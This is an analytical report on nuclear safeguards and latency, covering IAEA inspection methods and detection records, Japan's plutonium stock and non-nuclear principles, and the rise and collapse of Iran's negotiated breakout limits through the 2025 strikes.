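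Seals and cameras probably give better warning of breakout at a known plant than the material accounts do. An operator in a hurry has to move cylinders and reconnect machines, either in front of the cameras or after switching them off. Either should attract attention long before anyone closes the year's accounts. A broken seal or a dead camera does not prove that material is missing, so the agency measures the material to find out.

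How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a state could use the material in a weapon. For each kind of material, the IAEA estimates a "conversion time", the time needed to turn it into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA's 2001 glossary set corresponding detection goals, and the current edition keeps the same conversion times.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
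|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | one month |
| Other unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 3–12 months | one year |

These goals applied where the agency had not yet concluded that a state had no undeclared material, and it could accept longer ones elsewhere. The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else, including the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. On that assumption, the one-month goal is too slow for metal, because a state could take the metal the day after an inspection and have finished bomb parts two or three weeks before the next one. The goal is presumably a compromise between how often inspections would need to happen to give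 warning and how often inspectors can manage them.

The bottom row has a different problem, because its goal depends on the kind of material and not on how many centrifuges the state owns. An annual check would have been useless at Iran's two main plants in mid-2025, where breakout would have taken only about a week, but inspectors visited them far more often.

Safeguards agreements also limit how intrusive the agency can be. Routine inspections normally require 24 hours' notice for plutonium and for uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice for other material, though inspectors can make some visits unannounced. At centrifuge plants that declare enrichment of 5 percent or less, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that the plant isn't exceeding that level. The agreements cap inspection effort at about 2,700 person-days a year for a plant with 8 tonnes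 of plutonium, equivalent to seven inspectors on site every day, and at 50 person-days a year for a reactor.

Online enrichment monitors further shorten the delay before detection. The IAEA first used them at Natanz in January 2016, under the 2015 nuclear deal. The device sits on a pipe and counts gamma rays from the U-235 in the gas flowing through it. Combining that count with the gas's pressure and temperature gives the enrichment level continuously. Previously, inspectors took samples and waited for laboratory results. A monitor like this could reduce the delay to hours or days, but only while the state leaves it in place, and Iran removed the monitors in 2022.

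### Looking for what a state has not declared

All of these methods apply to places the IAEA already knows about. Until the 1990s the agency concentrated on those places, and Iraq showed how badly that approach could fail. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) write that the most significant changes in safeguards came after 1991.

Environmental sampling was one of the new tools. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with ultra-clean cotton cloths, and laboratories analyse individual particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Each particle keeps the enrichment level of the uranium it came from, so a speck of dust can reveal work that the operator never declared. Iran renovated a workshop called Kalaye Electric before it let inspectors take samples there in 2003, but they still found enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the site. Some of the particles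 were highly enriched, which was misleading because they appear to have come mostly from contaminated second-hand parts from Pakistan.

Sampling can catch changes at declared plants too. In January 2023 inspectors arrived unannounced at Fordow and found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way it had not declared. Swipe samples then showed uranium particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, above the 60 percent Iran had declared. Iran called the higher level an unintended fluctuation.

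The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, is a voluntary agreement that requires states to also declare uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also ask to visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site. They cannot search at will, because the protocol bars the agency from checking the state's information "mechanistically or systematically".

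According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of them also had the Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

### The record on undeclared work

Five cases make up most of the public record of large undeclared projects.

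| Project | Who exposed it, and how | Time since work began |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Inspectors with special post-war powers, guided by a defector and intelligence, in 1991 | about 9 years |
| Natanz, Iran | An Iranian exile group, at a press conference in 2002 | about 2 years |
| Fordow, Iran | American, British and French intelligence, in 2009 | about 3 years |
| Syria's reactor | Israeli intelligence, from photographs taken inside it, in 2007 | about 6 years |
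| North Korea's enrichment plant | North Korea, which showed it to visiting American scientists in 2010 | about 19 months |

In Iraq, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was safeguarding. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the project before Iraq had recovered the uranium. This seems to be the closest any state has come to a breakout with inspected material. Iraq evidently thought it could use the gap between visits.

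The two Iranian sites, Natanz and Fordow, were discovered at an earlier stage. Western intelligence agencies probably knew about Natanz before the exile group named it. Iran said it did not yet have to declare the plant, because the rules it then followed required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But its centrifuge research had begun in 1985, so the programme as a whole had stayed hidden for about 17 years. Iran told the IAEA about Fordow a few days before the American, British and French leaders announced it, apparently because it had learned that they knew.

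The IAEA learned of the Syrian reactor only when the United States briefed the agency in April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed it. By then Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building, but samples from the site still contained processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

After expelling inspectors in 2009, North Korea put its centrifuges into an existing building at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. Satellites could photograph only the roof. The 19 months in the table apply only to that building. American officials had already accused North Korea in 2002 of working on enrichment, and the visiting scientists suspected that it had practised elsewhere first.

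Routine inspections did not uncover any of these five projects. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed the wider record for lessons about monitoring AI chips and found that the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared plants. Inspectors looking for such plants rely on tips from national intelligence agencies as well as their own limited information. They have done better at catching false statements about places they could enter. In 1992 their chemical analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more times than it admitted.

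Baker also found no known major failure of the strongest version of the system, which includes the Additional Protocol. But none of the states in the table had the protocol in force while they were hiding their work. Iran applied it voluntarily from late 2003 and stopped in 2006, the year construction at Fordow picked up. A government that plans to cheat can decline to join, so the lack of known failures may partly reflect which states joined. South Korea offers better evidence that the protocol works. In 2004, soon after it took effect there, the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium four years earlier.

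The record leaves out any project that nobody has found. This makes detection look more reliable and faster than it is, because a plant that has stayed secret for 15 years adds nothing to the average delay. The record also leaves out projects that governments never started because they expected to be caught, which would count in the inspectors' favour. Nobody knows how large either group is, so the five cases are not enough to estimate the odds that a hidden plant will be found.

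The cases in Iraq, Iran and Syria suggest that warning on the covert route comes from the time it takes to build a plant. Outsiders had time to react because construction took years and they learned of it before the plant had produced enough material for a weapon. A finished secret plant, fed with uranium that is already highly enriched, could produce a bomb's worth in days or weeks, far less time than any delay in the table.

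### After detection

The IAEA cannot punish states itself. Its director general reports to a board of 35 governments, which can find a state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. Any of the council's five permanent members can then veto action. Each step takes time, and a government can prolong the process by repeatedly offering partial answers.

When the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions. Syria's case reached the Council in June 2011, over Russian and Chinese objections, almost four years after Israel bombed a reactor there. The Council took no action. The first UN sanctions on Iran came in December 2006, more than four years after the exposure of Natanz. The fast responses have come from governments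 acting outside this process. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor within months of obtaining photographs of it, without first telling the IAEA.

A year's warning, which negotiators treated as ample in 2015, would therefore have been too short for the Security Council in any of these cases. It might be enough for a country prepared to use force on its own. None of these governments was visibly weeks from a bomb when its case came up, so the Council might move faster in a real emergency, but this is untested.

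Iran has since shown that even a quick response can leave inspectors worse off. On 12 June 2025 the board adopted a resolution on Iran's breaches, which the United States and three European governments welcomed in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). Israel attacked the next day. By November the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the board described the Security Council's old resolutions on Iran as back in effect, but this did not get inspectors back into the bombed sites. The IAEA's director general was still asking for access at the Council in October 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). A month later, the same four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*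 (2026). Iran also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025. It has still not let inspectors see the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

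## Japan: a state that could build weapons and has not

Inspectors can count a state's plutonium, but whether its restraint lasts has to be judged from its history. Japan began separating plutonium on a large scale in 1977 and has never built a weapon, despite having three nuclear-armed neighbours (Russia, China and North Korea). People who think latency can be stable often cite it. But several possible causes of Japan's restraint, above all its alliance with the United States, have been present the whole time, so it is hard to tell whether the restraint would last without them.

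### The plutonium and the plants

At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Britain held 21.7 tonnes of it and France 12.8, because Japanese power companies had paid plants there to reprocess their spent fuel. The other 9.9 tonnes were in Japan, up from 8.6 a year earlier. By the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per weapon, the domestic stock alone would be enough for about 1,240 weapons.

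Japan separated no plutonium in 2025, but its domestic stock grew because France turned 1.3 tonnes of Japanese plutonium into reactor fuel and shipped it to the Takahama power station. The fuel is a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides called mixed oxide, or MOX. A bomb-maker would have to separate the plutonium from the uranium chemically, but fresh MOX is far less radioactive than spent fuel and so much easier to handle. About 7 tonnes of the domestic stock is MOX powder and similar material at reprocessing and fuel plants, and most of the rest is finished fuel.

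Japan's spent fuel contains another 201 tonnes of plutonium, but the country currently has no large plant that can extract it. It is decommissioning its old reprocessing plant at Tokai, where the plutonium accounts were once 206 kilograms short. The replacement, at Rokkasho in the north, has been under construction since 1993 and was originally due in 1997. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), the completion date has moved 27 times. It is now the end of March 2027. The governor of Aomori, the prefecture that hosts the plant, says it "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government insists the date stands.

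The governor is probably right. In June 2026 the plant's owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel, finished explaining the plant's design to the safety regulator, more than six months late. Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026) reported that the company then needed three or four months to prepare a corrected application, and that it was unclear when the review would end. In September the regulator was still telling the company to continue the work needed for that application, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026). Even under the company's own plan, summarised in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would produce its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028 and reach 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030.

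Rokkasho also has a centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for power reactors. For now, this plant contributes more to Japan's nuclear latency than the unfinished plant next to it.

Japan's space programme gives it part of what it would need to deliver a weapon. The Epsilon rocket burns solid fuel, as most modern long-range missiles do, and in 2010 a capsule from the Hayabusa probe survived re-entry from deep space. But a missile also has to work at short notice and carry a compact warhead that can withstand launch and re-entry. Two ground tests of a motor for an upgraded Epsilon ended in explosions in 2023 and 2024.

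The IAEA found no sign in 2025 that Japan had diverted nuclear material or was hiding any. Japan's ability to build nuclear weapons is large and well documented, so the dispute is about how it came to have that ability and why it has not built any.

### Decisions that left the option open

Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi argued that Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war, did not strictly forbid nuclear weapons, although he thought national policy should forbid them.

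Eisaku Satō became prime minister in late 1964, weeks after China's first nuclear test. He privately favoured a Japanese bomb. He also wanted the United States to return Okinawa, where it kept nuclear weapons that the Japanese public strongly opposed. In December 1967 Satō told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow anyone to bring them into the country, commitments that became known as the three non-nuclear principles.

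Within weeks Satō made the principles conditional. He presented them as one of four policies, alongside peaceful nuclear energy, disarmament and reliance on the American nuclear deterrent, and said Japan would follow them as long as the other three kept it safe. Parliament endorsed the principles in 1971, but the resolution did not have the status of law (Kommersant, *Беспринципная политика*, 2026), so a later government could drop them without repealing a law.

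Between 1968 and 1970, academics working for the Cabinet Research Office secretly studied the technical, economic, political and diplomatic sides of a Japanese bomb for Satō's government. They judged that Japan could make a small number of plutonium weapons fairly easily, but advised against it. They argued that the American deterrent was enough, that such a densely populated country would be extremely vulnerable in a nuclear war, and that a weapons programme would isolate Japan. The study became public only in 1994. It is good evidence of what officials were hearing at the time, but it can't have caused the three principles, because Satō announced them before the academics had reported.

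In an internal paper of September 1969, foreign ministry planners proposed that Japan do without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them, whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also wanted to prevent other countries from interfering with that potential. This was plainly a hedging strategy, but the cabinet never adopted it as policy.

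Japan signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976. Some conservatives in the governing party disliked giving up the weapons option, and the nuclear industry wanted assurance that inspections would be no more burdensome than those in Western Europe. The delay is consistent with both hedging and ordinary bargaining over commercial terms.

Much of Japan's reactor fuel came from the United States, so Japan needed American consent to reprocess it. In April 1977, when Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant was ready to start, President Carter turned against reprocessing because it risked spreading nuclear weapons. Japan argued that it needed the plutonium for energy because it had hardly any fuel of its own. That September the two governments agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years. Japan put off building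 a plant to convert the plutonium into pure oxide, and later made a plutonium-uranium mixture instead.

An agreement that took effect in 1988 replaced case-by-case US consent with 30 years of advance approval for Japan to extract plutonium from spent fuel. It also let the United States demand the return of the nuclear material and equipment it had supplied if Japan exploded a nuclear device. Since 2018 the agreement has continued automatically, and either side can end it with six months' notice.

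### How long Japan would need

Estimates of how long Japan would take to build a nuclear weapon range from weeks to five years. Breakout time is of little help here, because Japan already has tonnes of separated plutonium, although it is not weapon-grade. Most of the disagreement is about whether that plutonium would be good enough for a weapon, and how much of the remaining work Japan would have to start from scratch.

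Going by the Cabinet Office's figures, about 67 percent of the plutonium in Japan is fissile (Pu-239 and Pu-241). Weapon-grade plutonium is normally at least 93 percent Pu-239. Much of the rest of Japan's plutonium is Pu-240, which emits stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and shrink the explosion. This makes the material harder to use in a weapon, but the US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that a state could still build one with it. American scientists had tested a weapon in 1962 using plutonium they described as reactor-grade. The IAEA also uses the same figure for both grades, 8 kilograms, as the approximate amount from which a bomb could be made.

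The shortest figure, one to three weeks, is the IAEA's conversion time for plutonium like Japan's, which applies only if the rest of the bomb is ready. There is no public evidence that Japan has prepared the other parts. Joe Biden, then US vice-president, was presumably thinking of the stockpile when he said in 2016 that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight".

Press reports often cite estimates of around six months. These allow some time for weaponisation, but they assume that power-reactor plutonium is good enough for a weapon and that engineers do several jobs at once, as Wohlstetter did in his one-year estimate.

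At the other end, an internal Japanese government paper reported by the Sankei newspaper in December 2006 estimated that a prototype of a small warhead would take three to five years, 200 to 300 billion yen and several hundred engineers. It judged the plutonium from Japan's power reactors unsuitable and the enrichment plant too unreliable, so its schedule included new facilities to make better material. The estimate would be much shorter under the American view that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons.

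Japan could plausibly build a crude device in about a year if the government gave it priority, and somewhat sooner if it had prepared in secret. But one crude device would probably be of little use. To deter China, Japan would need a force that could survive a first strike, with compact warheads, missiles and probably submarines, and it has nowhere obvious to test a nuclear weapon. Building that force would take several years, during which Japan's neighbours would know what it was doing. The longer estimate is therefore probably more relevant to a Japanese prime minister deciding whether to build weapons.

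### Why Japan has held back

Japan's own governments have explained their restraint by the alliance with the United States. Satō's condition depended on it, and the academics of 1968–70 relied on it. The alliance also explains why Japan responded to North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and the growth of China's arsenal by asking for firmer American guarantees rather than building weapons. But an alliance can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea had one too when it started a weapons programme in the 1970s. The explanation would be properly tested if Japan still held back after an American withdrawal, or built a bomb while the guarantee still held, but neither has happened.

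Others put more weight on public opposition, which goes back to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a survey conducted in June and July 2026, 76 percent of respondents wanted to keep the three principles, according to Xinhua's *76 pct in Japan support upholding 3 nonnuclear principles* (2026). Global Times' *日本最新民调公布* (2026) reported that 77 percent in the same survey opposed hosting American nuclear weapons under a "nuclear sharing" arrangement. The broadcaster NHK found a smaller majority in a telephone poll of 1,205 adults, with 59 percent for defending the principles and 33 percent against, according to Sputnik's *民調：多數日本民眾支持堅持“無核三原則* (2026).

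The 17-point gap is too large to be sampling error alone, so differences in polling method or question wording probably explain part of it. These polls asked about all three principles together. Since the current debate is mostly about whether to allow American nuclear weapons into Japan, the 33 percent figure probably overstates support for a Japanese bomb.

It is less clear how far public opinion constrains a government. In April, the government lifted a decades-old ban on exporting lethal weapons. In the June–July survey, about 53 percent wanted to keep the ban or reconsider the policy, and another 36 percent wanted exports limited to non-lethal equipment. A bomb would meet much stronger opposition than arms exports, but the episode suggests that a government can act against majority opinion.

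The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in 2011 that so many actors could now block a change in Japanese nuclear policy that a dash for the bomb had become very hard to organise. These actors include ministries, power companies, regulators and the governors of prefectures with nuclear plants. Rokkasho's 27 postponements are good evidence that they can slow things down, but weaker evidence that they could stop a bomb project, because a cabinet that believed the country was in danger could try to override them or set up a separate project. Hymans's view would be in doubt if a government quickly removed the legal limits on military nuclear work and the governors and companies cooperated.

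Economic harm could also deter Japan from building weapons, even if nobody objected. Etel Solingen argued in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that Japan's leaders decided against nuclear weapons because their hold on power rested on economic growth and open trade. A weapons programme would put both at risk. It would also threaten the supply of reactor fuel, since Japan imports its uranium and the 1988 agreement lets the United States take material back.

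The fuel part of this argument is weaker than it looks. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut its reactors, and none ran between September 2013 and August 2015. Doing without nuclear power was expensive, but Japan managed. It showed no more interest in a bomb during this period, when it had less to lose from a fuel cutoff, although building one would still have threatened its trade and the alliance.

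### Whether the plutonium is a hedge

Unlike these explanations, hedging accounts for Japan's capability as well as its restraint. Ariel Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, treated Japan as the most prominent example of hedging. The 1969 foreign ministry paper and statements by some later politicians support his view. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, argued that Japan should keep its reactors partly because they would let it make a warhead quickly. He saw this as a form of deterrent, though he did not think Japan needed nuclear weapons.

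The rival account is that the plutonium is a by-product of a failed energy policy. Japan planned to use it in fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. Its prototype, Monju, had a sodium leak in 1995 and hardly ran again, and in 2016 the government decided to scrap it. Power companies planned instead to burn the plutonium as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel in 16 to 18 ordinary reactors by 2015, but later cut the target to 12 by 2030. Between 2018 and 2021 they used only about 0.35 tonnes a year in four reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023).

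Abandoning reprocessing is difficult because Japan has few other places to put its spent fuel. Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026) reported that the country was running out of storage space and had no workable plan for permanent disposal. Aomori accepted spent fuel at Rokkasho on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it, and under a 1998 agreement the fuel may have to leave if the project fails. It would go back to power stations with little room for it, and some of them might have to close. A plan to send about 400 tonnes of spent fuel to France is officially for research, but Matsukubo argues in *Reference Material* that its main purpose is to empty storage pools that are nearly full.

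This explains the delays, and why a government would persist with a plant that has little economic purpose even if nobody in it wanted a bomb. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023) attributes the delays partly to a company whose senior executives mostly come from its shareholders, particularly the power companies, and are not necessarily experts in reprocessing. A state that badly wanted the plutonium for weapons would presumably have chosen executives with that expertise.

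Japan has also given up material that a state determined to keep a weapons option would have kept. In 2016 it sent 331 kilograms of plutonium from a research facility at Tokai to the United States, along with highly enriched uranium. Much of this material was better suited to weapons than anything in the power companies' stock. Japan also leaves 78 percent of its separated plutonium in Britain and France, where it would be out of reach in a crisis.

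Japan's official policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, and since 2018 it has also promised to reduce its stock. Yet the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects the total to fall only to about 43.6 tonnes by March 2028 and then rise to as much as 45 tonnes a year later, once Rokkasho is running. At Takahama's planned consumption of 0.7 tonnes a year, using up the present stock would take more than 60 years, even if Japan separated no more plutonium. This makes the stated purpose hard to take literally, so neighbours can suspect a hedge without secret evidence.

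On balance, the by-product account better explains the size and location of Japan's plutonium stock, while hedging explains why some politicians are content to have it. Both can be true. The discovery of serious weapon-design work would be strong evidence of hedging, as would a decision to bring home the plutonium held abroad with no reactors ready to use it. If Japan abandoned the Rokkasho reprocessing plant once it had another place for spent fuel, that would favour the by-product account.

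### The debate in 2026

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, had long argued for changing the third principle, which bars bringing nuclear weapons into Japan. That December, an unnamed official in her office suggested that Japan should acquire its own nuclear weapons. The government replied that its policy had not changed and did not comment on the official's position.

In 1999 a deputy defence minister, Shingo Nishimura, had to resign after calling for a debate on nuclear weapons. The current defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, has argued repeatedly since July 2026 for discussing nuclear policy "without taboo", according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). Japanese politicians now face much less political risk in discussing nuclear weapons, though Japan is still a long way from building one.

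The government plans to revise Japan's three main security documents by the end of 2026. The current strategy, from 2022, commits Japan to keeping the three non-nuclear principles unchanged. In October Takaichi told parliament that her government was upholding them but that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording. By November the government was considering an exception that would let nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency while keeping the principles, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). The governing parties had begun talks on the text but had not published a decision by early December.

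The exception would have some precedent. In 2010 the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that a government might have to allow a temporary port call by an American ship carrying nuclear weapons if Japan's security depended on it. Japan had already secretly agreed to such visits under certain conditions during the Cold War, according to a Japanese foreign ministry panel's report cited by Lu (2026) in *Column*.

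One reason for the proposed change is a nuclear cruise missile the United States is developing for submarines that could visit its base at Yokosuka. The navy is not expected to deploy the missile until after 2032, according to Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026). Takaichi's coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, wants to review the third principle to make American protection more effective. The proposal would tie Japan more closely to the American deterrent while keeping the bans on making and possessing nuclear weapons. The alliance explanation would lead us to expect this from a government that feels less safe but still trusts its ally, or at least prefers it to the alternative.

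China's foreign ministry instead treated the official's remark of December 2025 as a sign of reviving Japanese militarism. Lu, writing for the state news agency Xinhua, called a change to the third principle the easiest first step towards Japan's nuclear ambitions. A Chinese expert quoted in *Takaichi’s claim on nuclear policy wording* (Sun, 2026) thought the talk of wording hid an intention to dismantle the limits on Japan's nuclear policy. Chinese state media have an interest in making Japan look dangerous, and these commentators offer no evidence of weapons work. Still, an outsider can't easily tell whether a government is reinforcing its alliance or preparing the public for a bomb, because both would begin with loosening the principles.

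In 2012 Japan's parliament added "national security" to the aims of the Atomic Energy Basic Act, which caused alarm in Seoul even though the act still limited nuclear energy to peaceful purposes. In July 2026 the Peace Foundation, a South Korean group, asked in a Pressian column, *핵에 여지두는 日 다카이치…'인도-태평양의 빛나는 등대' 될 수 있을까* (2026), whether Takaichi could be the "shining beacon of the Indo-Pacific" while leaving room for nuclear weapons. South Korea's reaction could matter more to Japan than China's, because South Korea, unlike China, has no nuclear weapons and could decide to build them.

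## Iran: a breakout limit set by treaty, then lost

Unlike Japan, Iran has negotiated a limit on its breakout time and has had its nuclear plants bombed. In July 2015 it agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on a deal meant to keep its breakout time at about a year for the next decade. The deal was a set of political commitments, though people often call it a treaty. The US Senate never ratified it, so a later president could leave it without asking Congress.

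### How a year became a set of limits

The one-year goal came from the United States. In April 2014 John Kerry, then secretary of state, told a Senate committee that Iran's breakout time was about two months and that six to twelve months would be a significant improvement. By early 2015 President Obama wanted at least a year. Officials argued that this would leave time to detect a breakout attempt, restore sanctions and, if sanctions failed, use force. They don't seem to have published a calculation for choosing twelve months rather than nine or fifteen. The figure was probably a compromise between what they wanted and what Iran would accept. The deal also allowed a faster response than the Security Council usually manages. Under "snapback", any party other than Iran could restore UN sanctions within about two months, and no permanent member of the Council could veto it.

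Negotiators then had to turn the one-year breakout time into limits on things that inspectors could count. *Uranium*, an assessment from the deal's early days, lists the main limits. Iran could keep 6,104 of its roughly 19,500 centrifuges, all of them first-generation IR-1s, and could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of those, at Natanz. It could not enrich beyond 3.67 percent or keep any uranium at Fordow. It also had to cut its stock of enriched uranium from nearly 12 tonnes to 300 kilograms.

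Under the separative work formula, these limits give a breakout time of about a year. This assumes Iran would make 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, about one significant quantity, and leave 0.4 percent U-235 in the tails. At 0.8 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s deliver about 4,050 SWU a year. The permitted 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas contain 203 kilograms of uranium, enough to make about 7 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium using 470 SWU. Iran would have to make the other 21 kilograms from natural uranium, which takes about 3,500 SWU. The total is about 3,970 SWU, which would take the centrifuges 11.8 months.

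The table repeats the calculation without one or both of the limits.

| Centrifuges | Unlimited stock at 3.67 percent | Stock of 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
| All those installed in late 2013 | 1.1 months | 2.5 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 5.3 months | 11.8 months |

Cutting the centrifuges makes breakout four to five times longer, and capping the stock more than doubles that time. Neither limit alone would have produced a one-year breakout time. The limit on enrichment level was just as necessary. In November 2013 Iran had 196 kilograms of gas enriched to nearly 20 percent, barely enough for one weapon, and 5,060 IR-1s could have finished enriching it in about six weeks.

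These are idealised times, and Iran could have shortened them by reinstalling its surplus centrifuges, which it put into storage instead of destroying.

### When the limits would have ended

The deal took effect in January 2016, and its limits were due to expire in stages. The cap on centrifuges would last until January 2026. Iran could then start replacing its IR-1 centrifuges, reportedly with a few thousand machines three to five times more powerful, and with still better ones after year 13 of the deal. The limits on enrichment level, stockpile size and Fordow would last until January 2031. After that, Iran could enrich any amount of uranium to any level, as long as it did so under inspection.

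*Uranium* contains conflicting estimates from its contributors of what breakout time would be by year 15. Some expected two to three months, about the same as before the deal, and others expected a few weeks. Obama conceded in an April 2015 interview that it could by then be close to zero. This decline was one of the main objections of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who argued that Iran could obey the deal, wait, and end up with an industrial enrichment programme that the rest of the world had approved. Supporters replied that Iran would reach that point sooner without a deal, and that some of the inspection rights would outlast the limits.

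### The fall from a year to about a week

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected to the expiry dates and to the lack of limits on Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran was complying at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026).

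Iran kept to the limits for about another year while it waited for European governments to make up for the lost trade. In mid-2019 it began to break them one at a time, usually announcing each step in advance and insisting it was reversible. It exceeded the caps on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level, then installed better centrifuges. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April, days after sabotage at Natanz.

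| Date | Estimated breakout time | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 1–2 months | *Uranium* |
| 2015, before the limits | 2–3 months | *Uranium* |
| January 2016 | about 12 months, or 7–8 if Iran reinstalled stored centrifuges | US officials; Albright and Burkhard |
| February 2020 | 3.1–4.6 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| 2022 | about a week | Congressional Research Service |
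| February 2023 | about 12 days | Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, to Congress |
| July 2024 | 1–2 weeks | Antony Blinken, secretary of state |
| Before the June 2025 strikes | 1–2 weeks | US intelligence |

The small movements at the bottom of the table probably mean nothing, because the estimates came from different people with different assumptions. By then breakout time was also no longer very informative, because it could hardly fall any further while the number of weapons Iran could make material for kept rising. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) found in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that Iran could produce more weapon-grade uranium in November 2024 than in August. The same month, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of 60 percent uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*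 describes this as retaliation for a critical resolution by the IAEA's board.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations for the first time in nearly two decades, according to Alvira's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026). The finding concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities, which the agency had traced at some sites to work Iran did before 2003.

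Israel attacked the next day. Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, or perhaps a few months. US intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. According to Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, US agencies and the IAEA believe Iran halted its warhead programme in 2003, while Israel contends that Iran secretly kept key parts of it.

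When the attack began, Iran had about 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 percent material and estimated the rest from the plants' operating records. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that the 60 percent material could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Another 6,024 kilograms, enriched to up to 5 percent, would be enough for about ten more but would require far more enrichment work.

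The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running. Albright's institute estimated that nearly 22,000 centrifuges were knocked out (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

Trump claimed that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Within days, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in an early assessment that they had set it back by a few months (MPR News, *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back*, 2025). The uncertainty was partly about the uranium. Satellite images from just before the American strikes showed bulldozers and trucks, which led experts to speculate that Iran had moved its stock (Fortune, 2025). As the attacks began, Iran had told the IAEA that it had taken "special measures"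 to protect its nuclear material and would explain them later.

### What the inspectors lost

Iran had already limited monitoring in February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Since then the IAEA has not known how many centrifuges Iran has. The June 2025 attacks ended most of the remaining monitoring. The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing started and withdrew its staff by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

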